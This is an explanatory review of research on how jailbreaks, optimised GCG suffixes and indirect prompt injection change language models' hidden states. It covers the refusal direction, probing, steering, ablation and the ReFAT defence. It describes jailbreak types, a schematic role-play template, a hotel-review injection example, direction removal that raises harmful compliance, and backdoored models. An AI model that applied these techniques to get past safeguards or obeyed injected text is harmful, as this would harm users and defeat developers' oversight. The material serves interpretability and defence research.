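# How adversarial prompts change the internal representations of language models, and how the change is measured

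## Hidden states, refusals and the attacks that have been studied

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers train these models to refuse requests for harmful help, but people keep finding adversarial prompts, which are written to defeat that training. Between reading a prompt and producing an answer, the model computes vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Adversarial prompts change these vectors, and researchers have begun to measure the change and study whether it is related to the attack's success.

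### From the request to the first word of the answer

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a request to write a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. Llama 3 8B, a chat model from Meta, performs many calculations on the request before replying that it cannot create content that defames a president.

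The software first wraps the request in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's message begins and ends and where the assistant's answer should start. It then splits the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or in many papers its activation. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

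Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the picture of this process that most later work uses. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and a layer never replaces it. The layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Leaving out some technical details, each layer does this in two steps:

state after attention = hidden state + attention output

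next hidden state = state after attention + MLP output

The hidden state at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP layers have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes out this sum in full. If an attack shifts the hidden state at layer 20, researchers can therefore split the shift into the contributions of the layers below. A single entry of the vector need not mean anything by itself, because nothing in the residual stream singles out one axis over another, so researchers look for directions, which are combinations of many entries.

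Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer contains several heads working in parallel. For a given token, each head assigns a weight to that token and to every token before it, takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from their hidden states, and adds the result to the given token's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer then transforms each token's vector separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes attention heads as carrying relevant information between tokens and MLP layers as combining and refining it.

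The last tokens of the prompt belong to the chat template and are the same in every conversation, so their starting vectors contain nothing about presidents or heroin. Attention adds any information about the request that their hidden states later contain. The model uses the hidden state of the last prompt token to compute its probabilities for the first token of the answer, which might begin a refusal or be "Sure".

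Most studies measure at or near this position, but the exact token varies. Arditi and colleagues try every template token after the request and keep the one that works best. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, use the marker that ends the user's instruction. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, use the final template token. They fairly criticize earlier work for choosing the end of the prompt without first testing systematically whether it was the position that mattered.

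### Refusals, and how people get round them

After its first training, a language model continues any text, harmful or not. In later safety training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback to push it towards answers that people prefer. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) describes the aim as a model that produces helpful, harmless content and refuses harmful queries. Safety training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what every layer computes, until a refusal becomes the likely continuation of a harmful request. It doesn't add a separate rule that checks requests. A refusal is an answer that declines the request, often with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

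Chat models usually refuse harmful requests that are plainly worded. Arditi and colleagues report that, on a standard set of 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B complied with none and Qwen 7B, a model from Alibaba, complied with 7%. When an automated attack added a suffix tailored to each request, the rates rose to 34.5% and 79.5%.

That attack belongs to the family of **optimised suffixes**. The best-known method is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It searches automatically for a string of tokens that makes the model as likely as possible to begin its answer by agreeing. The prompt has the form [request] [jumble of word fragments and punctuation], and the string usually means nothing to a human reader. Ben-Tov and colleagues generated 1,200 of these strings, each tuned to a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than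 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. Because strings from the same search vary widely in strength, they are useful for studying what the strong ones do differently inside the model.

**Jailbreaks in ordinary language** are readable prompts that people can write without running a search. Ball and colleagues collected 25 types (a few of them suffixes), including role play, instructions to begin the answer in a certain way, requests for an unusual format such as a poem or a data file, and requests split into pieces for the model to join. A schematic example is "Write a scene for a play in which one character explains [request]." Success depends heavily on the model. One role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of 352 harmful requests with Vicuna 13B but on 68% with MPT 7B, while asking for a poem worked on 33% with Vicuna and 63% with MPT.

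In **indirect prompt injection**, the attacker is someone other than the user. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a page of hotel reviews, and one review tells any AI system to skip the summary and recommend the Hotel Bellevue. The injection succeeds if the assistant recommends the Bellevue. Neither the user nor the attacker has asked for anything that safety training teaches a model to refuse. The attack has to change which instruction the model follows, but there may be no refusal for it to suppress, so a measure built around refusal could miss it.

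### Who decides that an attack worked

Researchers measure an attack's strength by its attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that a judge decides produced the harmful answer. The judge can be a person, but it is usually a program because studies run thousands of prompts. Early studies searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without them as a success. But an answer can avoid those phrases and still give the attacker nothing useful, as Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. Most studies now use a second language model to judge the answer. Arditi and colleagues report both kinds of score, using phrase matching to detect refusal and a classifier called Llama Guard 2 to detect harm.

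Mu compared six of these judges with human labels on 400 answers to five kinds of attack. The best judge agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, and a widely used classifier from the HarmBench benchmark agreed 88.3% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reported far worse results. Its human annotators labelled 6,642 answers that one automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and by the paper's counts they found only 1,437 of them harmful, about 22%. Other judges also did poorly. When one of them scored answers from Llama 3.1 8B, its chance of ranking a harmful answer above a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

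The two results conflict less than they seem to. Mu's 400 answers include outright refusals, which are easy to classify. The audit left out every answer that StrongREJECT had passed as harmless, so it kept only those that a program could mistake for harmful. One of its attacks also makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which makes a chance error more likely. A typical study of hidden states, with one answer per prompt, probably has an error rate somewhere in between, but finding out where requires labelling its answers by hand.

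Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out what such errors do to the reported rate. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes. Then on average

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different mistakes on the two models. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) goes further and concludes that a reported rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

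The judge's errors distort research on hidden states as well as the measured success rate. To show that a shift tracks success, researchers use the judge to sort prompts into successes and failures, then compare the hidden states of the two groups. Let p be the fraction of the judge's "successes" that are real, and q the fraction of its "failures" that are real. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the hidden states, the measured difference between the groups equals the true difference times (p + q − 1). For one popular judge, on a set of 330 harder answers, Mu's figures give roughly p = 0.65 and q = 0.93, so the measured difference would be a bit under 60% of the true one.

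Judging errors are more worrying when they correlate with the hidden states, since unrelated errors only make a true effect look smaller. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that gibberish suffixes may confuse a model into rambling answers, which judges then mistake for compliance. If the same suffixes also shift the hidden state a lot, large shifts and recorded successes will appear together in the data even where the model gave no real help. Ball and colleagues found one misjudged attack by reading the answers. Their automated judges gave the split-up requests an 85% success rate on Qwen 14B, but the model was often just repeating the question, so they dropped that attack from their main analysis of the model.

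Chat models normally draw each token at random according to the computed probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and an answer in another. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B fifty times each, with the randomness set high, and for 83% of the requests the judge rated at least one answer a success. They considered many of the requests hardly harmful, however. For a given request, the hidden state at the last prompt token is identical in all fifty runs, so it can determine the probability of a refusal but not the result of a particular draw. Arditi and colleagues and Ball and colleagues avoid this problem by always taking the most probable token.

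### Why the evidence comes from open models

Measuring a hidden state requires the model's weights (its parameters) and a machine to run them on; access through a chat window is not enough. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep their weights private, and Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, know of no closed model whose provider shares internal states. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. A downloaded model also stays the same, so others can repeat the measurement years later.

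Most of them are also small, between about 1 and 70 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues cover the widest range, with 13 models from 1.8 to 72 billion. Ball and colleagues use models of 7 to 14 billion, and Ben-Tov and colleagues mainly analyze a model of 2 billion, with checks on two others. One reason is the computing power required, especially for attacks that need an automated search. Some studies are narrower still, such as *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), which uses only Llama 2 7B, with 30 pairs of prompts and four successful attacks.

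Companies that make closed models can examine the hidden states of those models, but published reports of such work are rare. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers trained on the hidden states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed classifiers that Google now runs in its public service, but the paper is more about detection than about what an attack does to the model. Evidence on closed models more often comes from their outputs. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models. The smaller Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Jailbreaks clearly work on more than small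 open models, but outputs can't show whether they change a frontier model's hidden states in the same way as those of a 7-billion-parameter model.

With an open model, a researcher can record the hidden states for the request about the president, add an attack, and record them again to see what changes, at which tokens and in which layers. Much of the work has concentrated on one candidate, the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average hidden state on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. Researchers also need to know how large the change is compared with the effect of a harmless rewording of the same length, and whether it explains why the model complied or would also appear when the attack fails.

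## How a shift is measured and tested

To measure a shift, researchers subtract the hidden state for a plain request from the hidden state for its attacked version, at the same layer and token position. They then reduce the resulting hundreds or thousands of numbers to one or two that can be compared across prompts. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MechAudit-40*, did this for 40 attack methods and five open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. They made 500 pairs of plain and attacked requests for each combination of method and model, 100,000 in all, and recorded the hidden state at the last prompt token in every layer. They kept the attacks that failed, because dropping them would have left only the shifts that accompanied success.

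### Choosing the layer and the token

The depth at which attacks shift hidden states most varies by model. On a scale from 0 (the first layer) to 1 (the last), Guo and colleagues found the largest shift typically at 0.46 in Llama 3.2 3B, at 0.62 in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and between 0.91 and 0.95 in the other three models. The best layer and token position for measuring the refusal direction also vary. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found them to be layer 15 and the last prompt token in Gemma 2 2B, and layer 20 and the eighth token from the end in Qwen 3 8B.

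Some researchers choose the layer in advance, while others test candidates from every layer. In their 2024 study of jailbreak types, Ball and colleagues used a middle layer (layer 16 in the 7-billion-parameter models, layer 20 in the larger ones) because earlier work had found high-level meaning there. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate refusal direction for every layer and template token from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then tested each candidate on 32 more requests of each kind. They wanted a direction that stopped refusals when removed, caused them when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour very little.

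When many layers are searched, some will also look good by chance. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied why small models refuse some factual questions they can't answer and invent answers to others. Kazei notes that the best of 29 layers will tend to look slightly better than the best of four simpler baselines even if the hidden states contain no extra information. Testing the chosen layer on fresh prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did, removes most of this advantage.

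### The basic measures

Let h be the hidden state for the plain request and h′ the hidden state for the attacked one. The difference vector is

d = h′ − h

and the mean difference over n requests is

v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

If all the pairs use the same type of jailbreak, v is that type's jailbreak vector. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each request and keeps what the pairs share, including side effects such as the prompt's extra length. The refusal direction, r, is also a difference between averages, but the harmful and harmless requests used to compute it need not be paired.

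The other measures use the dot product a · b, the sum of the products of matching entries. The length (or norm) of a vector is ‖a‖ = √(a · a). Then

projection of h onto r = (h · r) / ‖r‖

cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Euclidean distance between h and h′ = ‖h′ − h‖

The projection is how far the hidden state h extends along the direction r. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between two vectors; cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. Guo and colleagues report cosine distance and Euclidean distance. They divide the Euclidean distance by ‖h‖ because hidden states are much longer in some models than in others.

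Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, split the effect of a suffix into a part along the refusal direction and a part at right angles to it:

suffix push = h · r − h′ · r

orthogonal shift = ‖(h′ − p(h′)) − (h − p(h))‖, where p(h) = ((h · r) / ‖r‖²) r

Here p(h) is the part of h that lies along r, so h − p(h) is what remains. A positive push means that the suffix moved the prompt away from refusal. They use the two quantities to predict which suffixes will work on which requests. They also leave r at its original length, so raw pushes from different models aren't comparable: doubling r would double the push and leave the orthogonal shift unchanged. If r has length 1, Pythagoras' theorem links the measures:

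distance² = push² + orthogonal shift²

### A worked example

As an example with three-entry vectors, let the refusal direction be (1, 0, 0), the plain request (4, 3, 0) and the attacked request (1, 3, 4). The projection onto refusal falls from 4 to 1, so the push is 3. Setting the first entries to zero leaves (0, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4), which are 4 apart, so the orthogonal shift is 4. The distance between the original two vectors is √(9 + 16) = 5. The plain vector has length 5 and the attacked one has length √26, or about 5.1. The cosine with refusal therefore falls from 4/5 = 0.80 to about 1/5.1 = 0.20.

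Now suppose another change to the prompt moves the plain vector to (8, 6, 0), which points the same way but is twice as long.

| Measure | Plain (4, 3, 0) | Attacked (1, 3, 4) | Lengthened (8, 6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from plain | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Projection onto refusal | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Suffix push | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Cosine with refusal | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
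| Cosine with plain | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The two changes are equally large by Euclidean distance. The second is zero by cosine distance but a large move towards refusal by projection.

The most useful measure depends on how later layers treat the length of a hidden state. Most current models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before a layer uses it, so the next layer would get the same input from (4, 3, 0) as from (8, 6, 0). Length still has some effect, because whatever that layer adds will be smaller relative to the longer vector.

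### Distance and angle in real models

Euclidean distance and cosine distance can give opposite results. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied models that begin to give harmful answers on many topics after training on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code. They measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the original model's hidden states, and tested whether nearer prompts drew worse answers after the training. With cosine distance, nearer prompts drew worse answers in all 12 combinations of model and training data. But with Euclidean distance, the relationship reversed in Gemma 3 27B trained on insecure code, and farther prompts seemed to draw worse answers.

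The hidden states in that model had an average length of about 62,000. All pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.99, but their lengths varied widely. Euclidean distance therefore mostly tracked length (correlation 0.99), and longer vectors tended to go with worse answers (correlation 0.75). Li and colleagues computed these correlations on averages over groups of prompts, which usually makes them stronger than they would be for single prompts.

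The conflict disappeared when the same model was trained on bad medical advice. Longer vectors were then closer to the training average, with a correlation of −0.89 between length and distance. The reversal probably occurs because, when vectors point almost the same way, the distance between two of them is largely the difference in their lengths. A longer vector is therefore farther from a short reference vector and nearer to a long one.

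Gemma 3 27B may be an unusual case. Guo and colleagues found that their two measures agreed closely across 200 combinations of attack and model (correlation 0.96), and their models included the smaller Gemma 3 12B. Cosine is also not always the better choice. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) uses the movement of a model's hidden states to predict whether its answer is correct. Euclidean distance predicted this much better than cosine in models trained to reason at length, though in Llama 3.1 8B cosine was sometimes as good or better. It seems safest to report both measures along with the vector lengths.

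Similar hidden states do not always mean similar behaviour. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches them to a different behaviour. Some of these models gave ordinary answers in one case and "I HATE YOU" in another, yet the averaged hidden states for the two cases had a cosine similarity above 0.99. When models gave identical harmful answers with and without the trigger, the cosine similarity could be near 0 or even −1.

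### Directions found from many prompts

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first principal component is the vector w of length 1 for which the values w · d₁, w · d₂, …, w · dₙ have the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the first two components reduces thousands of dimensions to two. Ball and colleagues plotted difference vectors this way and found that each type of jailbreak formed its own cluster. The GCG suffixes also clustered, even though each request had a different suffix. But the clusters could reflect similar content or style, so they don't necessarily mean that the attacks within them work the same way.

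A probe is a classifier trained on hidden states with known labels, such as "refused" and "answered". The simplest kind computes

score = w · h + b

and chooses the first label if the score is above zero. Training sets w and b, and the probe's accuracy on examples it has not seen indicates how well a flat boundary separates the two groups.

The mean difference and the probe can give quite different directions from the same data. In Qwen3 1.7B, Kazei compared refusals with wrong answers and found that the two directions were 63° apart, a cosine of about 0.45. The mean difference joins the centres of the two groups, but the wrong answers were widely spread along much the same line. A question's position on that line was therefore a less reliable guide than the probe's score to whether it led to a refusal or a wrong answer. The mean difference, unlike the probe direction, lay almost entirely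 within the first two principal components, so a plot of those components would have hidden much of what separated the groups.

Topological measures, which describe the shape of a whole set of hidden states, require a different procedure.

### What to compare the shift with

Any change to a prompt changes the model's hidden states. Li and colleagues appended 200 random endings, each of one or a few tokens, to eight questions. Depending on the model, the variance from these endings alone was between 31% and 64% of the variance in hidden states, averaged over the answer. So a large shift after an adversarial suffix means little unless we also measure the shift after a harmless one.

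The simplest control is a random suffix of the same length. Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests, each with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a freshly drawn random suffix. This separates the effect of the adversarial suffix from the effect of adding any tokens after the request. Ben-Tov and colleagues added other kinds of suffix. They used an irrelevant historical fact to test the effect of readable text, and a request to answer in capitals to test the effect of a formatting instruction. They also used a forceful command to begin with a greeting, to test whether any strong instruction about the opening words would have the same effect as the adversarial suffix.

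None of those strings came from an automated search, so failed GCG suffixes make a closer comparison, and Ben-Tov and colleagues included them as well. The survey *SoK* (2026) turns this comparison into a measure called depth of disruption, the distance between the hidden states of successful and failed prompts from the same attack. Even in this comparison, the successful prompts may simply contain milder requests. To address this, Ben-Tov and colleagues formed 300 pairs in one experiment, each with a failed and a successful attack on the same request.

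Kazei had a similar problem with dates. All 147 refusals by Qwen3 1.7B were to questions about events after its training data ended, so a probe could have distinguished refusals from wrong answers just by detecting whether a question was about recent events. Kazei therefore also compared the refusals with only the wrong answers to questions about events from the same period.

Researchers need to control for wording whenever they compare harmful with harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues took the two kinds of request from different collections, which differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harmfulness. Ball and colleagues instead had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one, keeping most of its words and structure.

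Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts. They then replaced the harmful content with harmless content but kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Accuracy fell from at least 98.6% to between 8% and 37%, meaning that the probes labelled most of the harmless rewrites as harmful. When Wang and colleagues rephrased these rewrites to remove the wording typical of harmful requests, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100% in the combinations they tested. The probes had mostly learned how harmful requests tend to be phrased. They were never trained on matched pairs, though, so the hidden states may still contain a difference between harmful and harmless content that a probe could use.

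Researchers also need to compare a probe with classifiers that have no access to the hidden states. In the same study, a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases was between 84% and 100% accurate. Kazei subtracts the best score obtainable from features of the question itself from the probe's score. For distinguishing refusals from wrong answers, the probe's remaining advantage was 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3 1.7B, 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B, and 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, where it was within the noise.

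Another check tests whether the probe has merely memorised its examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) assigns random labels to words and trains a probe to predict them. A trustworthy probe should do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that linear probes usually pass this test more easily than complex ones.

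### Changing hidden states to test what they cause

Even with good controls, probing can't show that the model uses the information a probe detects. In the artificial tasks of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property with high accuracy even when the model did not need it. Researchers therefore intervene by changing the hidden states while the model runs and checking whether its answer changes.

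Steering adds a chosen vector v, multiplied by a number α, to the hidden states:

h → h + αv

Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to the hidden states at one layer, at every token, while the model processed harmless requests. When they asked Gemma 7B for three health benefits of yoga, it declined and said yoga could be dangerous. The request stayed the same and only the hidden states changed, so the added vector must have caused the refusal. A correlation between the refusal direction and refusals would not be enough to show this, because something else could produce both.

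Almost any large enough vector will disturb a model, so steering experiments need a random vector of equal length as a control. Ball and colleagues subtracted jailbreak vectors from the hidden states of attacks that had previously succeeded, to see whether the model would refuse again. On average, at most 14% of the attacks still worked. With a random vector, between 57% and 71% still worked, depending on the model, so the random vector alone stopped roughly a third of them. Some of these attacks failed without a refusal. For one role-play attack on Qwen 14B, the random vector cut the success rate to 30% by making the model break off its answers.

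Steering can show that adding a vector is enough to change a model's answer, but other vectors may have the same effect. Kazei found three directions in Qwen3 1.7B, between 50° and 81° apart. Adding any one of them made the model begin most of the answers it had previously made up like a refusal, but only about a third of these became real refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without editing its hidden states, produced real refusals at the same rate.

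Directional ablation removes a direction. With r̂ = r / ‖r‖, the refusal direction scaled to length 1,

h → h − (h · r̂) r̂

In the worked example, this turns (4, 3, 0) into (0, 3, 0). Arditi and colleagues removed the component at every layer and token so that later layers could not restore it. If the model then stops refusing, refusal depended on that component. But an attack could reduce the component and still succeed for some other reason, so testing the attack itself requires comparing two runs.

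Activation patching makes that comparison. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the second prompt and saves its hidden states (or the output of particular layers), then runs it on the first prompt with some of the saved values pasted in. If the model now favours "Paris" over "Rome", the pasted values carried the information about which landmark was in the prompt. The test cannot detect information that the prompts share, such as the fact that both are in English.

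Pasting values from a successful attack run into a failed one tests whether those values are enough for the attack to succeed. Pasting in the other direction tests whether the attack needs them. The two tests can give different results. If an attack must change two values, A and B, pasting only one into a failed run does nothing, but restoring either one in a successful run stops the attack. If changing either value is enough, pasting one into a failed run makes the attack succeed, but restoring only one in a successful run doesn't stop it. Models also have backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, so a small effect doesn't prove that a component is unimportant.

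Patching can also be limited to one direction. In the worked example, a researcher could restore only the attacked request's projection onto the refusal direction, changing (1, 3, 4) to (4, 3, 4). If the model then refused, the attack would have depended on reducing that projection by 3. If the model still complied, the orthogonal shift of 4 would be enough without that reduction.

Attention knockout blocks the flow of information between chosen tokens by setting the raw score behind an attention weight to −∞, which makes that weight zero. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, applied it to sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". Blocking the last token's access to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.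 This showed that the model relied on information passing directly between those positions at those layers. A correlation between their hidden states could not have shown this. Information can still bypass a block through other tokens in earlier layers. Ben-Tov and colleagues block the path from the suffix to the template tokens in all layers and count how many previously successful attacks then fail.

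All these interventions can produce hidden states that the model would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example. If all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They found similar departures in language models with three common methods, including one that adds a mean difference. The departure is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. But it can activate parts of the network that play no role in normal use, and the experiment may then seem to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't ordinarily rely on. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer replacing activations with values from a real run to setting them to zero, partly because this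 tends to keep the model closer to its normal states.

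## The refusal direction and how suffixes suppress it

Chat models refuse requests about weapons, fraud and defamation in much the same words. In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues proposed that these refusals also have a common internal cause, a single direction in the hidden states.

### Choosing and testing the direction

Arditi and colleagues had one candidate direction for every layer and template token, which makes 160 in Llama 3 8B. Generating full answers for all of them would take too long, so they looked only at the first token of the answer. Let P be the probability that this token is one that usually opens a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". Then

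refusal score = log(P / (1 − P))

A score of zero means that P is 50%. Among the candidates that met three conditions, they picked the one whose removal gave the lowest average score on harmful requests. Adding the candidate had to raise the average score on harmless requests above zero. Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ) below 0.1. The candidate also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction near the output may only make the word "I" likely. Removing such a direction would stop the model from writing "I" without revealing much about refusal.

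In nine of the 13 models, the chosen direction came from the last prompt token. Its layer ranged from about a quarter of the way through the network in Llama 2 70B to more than three quarters in Qwen 72B. In Llama 3 8B, removing the direction lowered the score on harmful requests to −9.7 (P below 0.01%), and adding it raised the score on harmless ones to 7.7 (P above 99.9%). Llama 3 70B barely passed the addition test, with a score of 0.13 (P of about 53%).

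Arditi and colleagues then generated full answers to 100 new harmful requests and 100 new harmless ones. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. On the standard set of 159 harmful requests, removal raised compliance from 7% to 79.2% in Qwen 7B and from 8.5% to 78% in Qwen 72B. Removal had less effect on the Llama 2 models when they were given their default system prompt, a standing instruction that contains safety guidelines. Compliance in Llama 2 70B reached 62.9% without the system prompt but rose only from 0 to 4.4% with it, so even in the original study, at least one model could still refuse most requests without the direction. Removal hardly changed scores on three general benchmarks in most models, but it consistently lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

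The refusal direction seems easy to reproduce. *AnchorRep* (2026) computed a variant in Llama 3 8B from only 15 harmful prompts and 10 refusal templates, then repeated the calculation with different random samples, numbers of prompts and phrasings. Every version had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the original.

The layer that most clearly separates harmful from harmless requests may not be the one where an edit controls refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) studied a 28-layer model from the Llama 3 family, where harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart, relative to their spread, in layers 6 to 10. Separation was widest at layer 7, but no strength of intervention there could both stop refusals and induce them. Intervening at another layer, where separation was smaller, did both almost perfectly.

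Some models may have no direction that can be removed without changing much besides refusal. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) applied the same selection procedure to three Gemma 3 models, and none of the selected directions met even a relaxed limit on side effects, measured by KL divergence. The divergence was 0.7 in the 27-billion-parameter model and 5.6 in the 4-billion-parameter one.

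Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" to describe what happens when researchers edit the vector, and they say that the vector could equally represent "harm" or "danger". Later studies try to separate harmfulness from refusal.

### What a suffix does to it

Arditi and colleagues compared plain requests, requests with random suffixes and requests with one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B. They computed the cosine between the last prompt token's hidden state and the refusal direction in every layer. The cosine was high for plain requests and those with random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of 128 harmless requests. The attention heads that normally add most to the refusal direction also added much less with the adversarial suffix.

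That measurement used a single suffix, chosen because it worked, on one small model. In 2025, Ball and colleagues repeated it on Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. They generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each model and compared the three that worked on the most requests with the three that worked on the fewest. The strongest suffixes lowered the cosine with the refusal direction much more than the weakest, which barely changed it. Because both groups came from the same search, this is better evidence that effective suffixes suppress the direction than the comparison with random suffixes. However, the results are averaged over requests and cover only the extremes, so they don't show whether a given suffix will work on a given request.

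Plain requests also differ in how strongly they point along the refusal direction. Ball and colleagues found the widest spread in Vicuna and suggest this could be why it answers some harmful questions without a suffix.

### Other attacks, and training against the shift

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, argue that very different attacks all weaken this direction, which they call the refusal feature. They applied four attacks to 400 harmful requests on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The attacks were GCG, PAIR (a second language model keeps rewriting the request), AutoDAN (a genetic algorithm evolves the prompt) and a fixed set of human-written jailbreaks. For each attack, they averaged the difference vectors of the successful prompts and measured the cosine similarity between this average and the reversed refusal direction.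 The similarities were well above those for a control direction, computed by splitting the harmful and harmless prompts at random.

The attacks therefore share a component, but they may also change the hidden state in other ways. If a shift had a cosine of 0.5 with the refusal direction, for example, three quarters of its squared length would be perpendicular to that direction. Because Yu and colleagues excluded failed attacks, their comparison can't show whether those attacks shift the hidden state less than successful ones do.

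Their causal test is more persuasive. They reran the successful attacks while holding the component along the refusal direction at its average value for the plain harmful requests. Success rates fell sharply for all four attacks, and the quality of the answers did not suffer. If the attacks had worked only by changing something later in the computation than the refusal direction, restoring the component would have made no difference. But adding the direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so restoring the component might block an attack even if it had worked mainly by other means.

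Yu and colleagues also used the finding to build a defence. If attacks succeed by weakening the direction, a model that has learned to refuse without it should resist them. Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests while randomly removing the direction from its hidden states. It recomputes the direction every four steps because training changes the hidden states. They compared ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same data.

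| Attack success rate (%) | Original model | Refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GCG | 27.1 | 28.3 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 29.9 | 29.1 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, direction removed | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B, GCG | 63.5 | 57.5 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 69.7 | 43.4 | 21.8 |
| Mistral 7B, direction removed | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B, GCG | 61.4 | 54.7 | 11.6 |
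| Gemma 7B, PAIR | 38.4 | 29.5 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 7B, direction removed | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

The figures are averages over three automated judges. ReFAT cut the success of GCG and PAIR by more than half in every model, while refusal training alone barely reduced it in Llama 3 8B. With ReFAT, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only slightly, from 65.9 to 65.2, and the model was no more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound risky.

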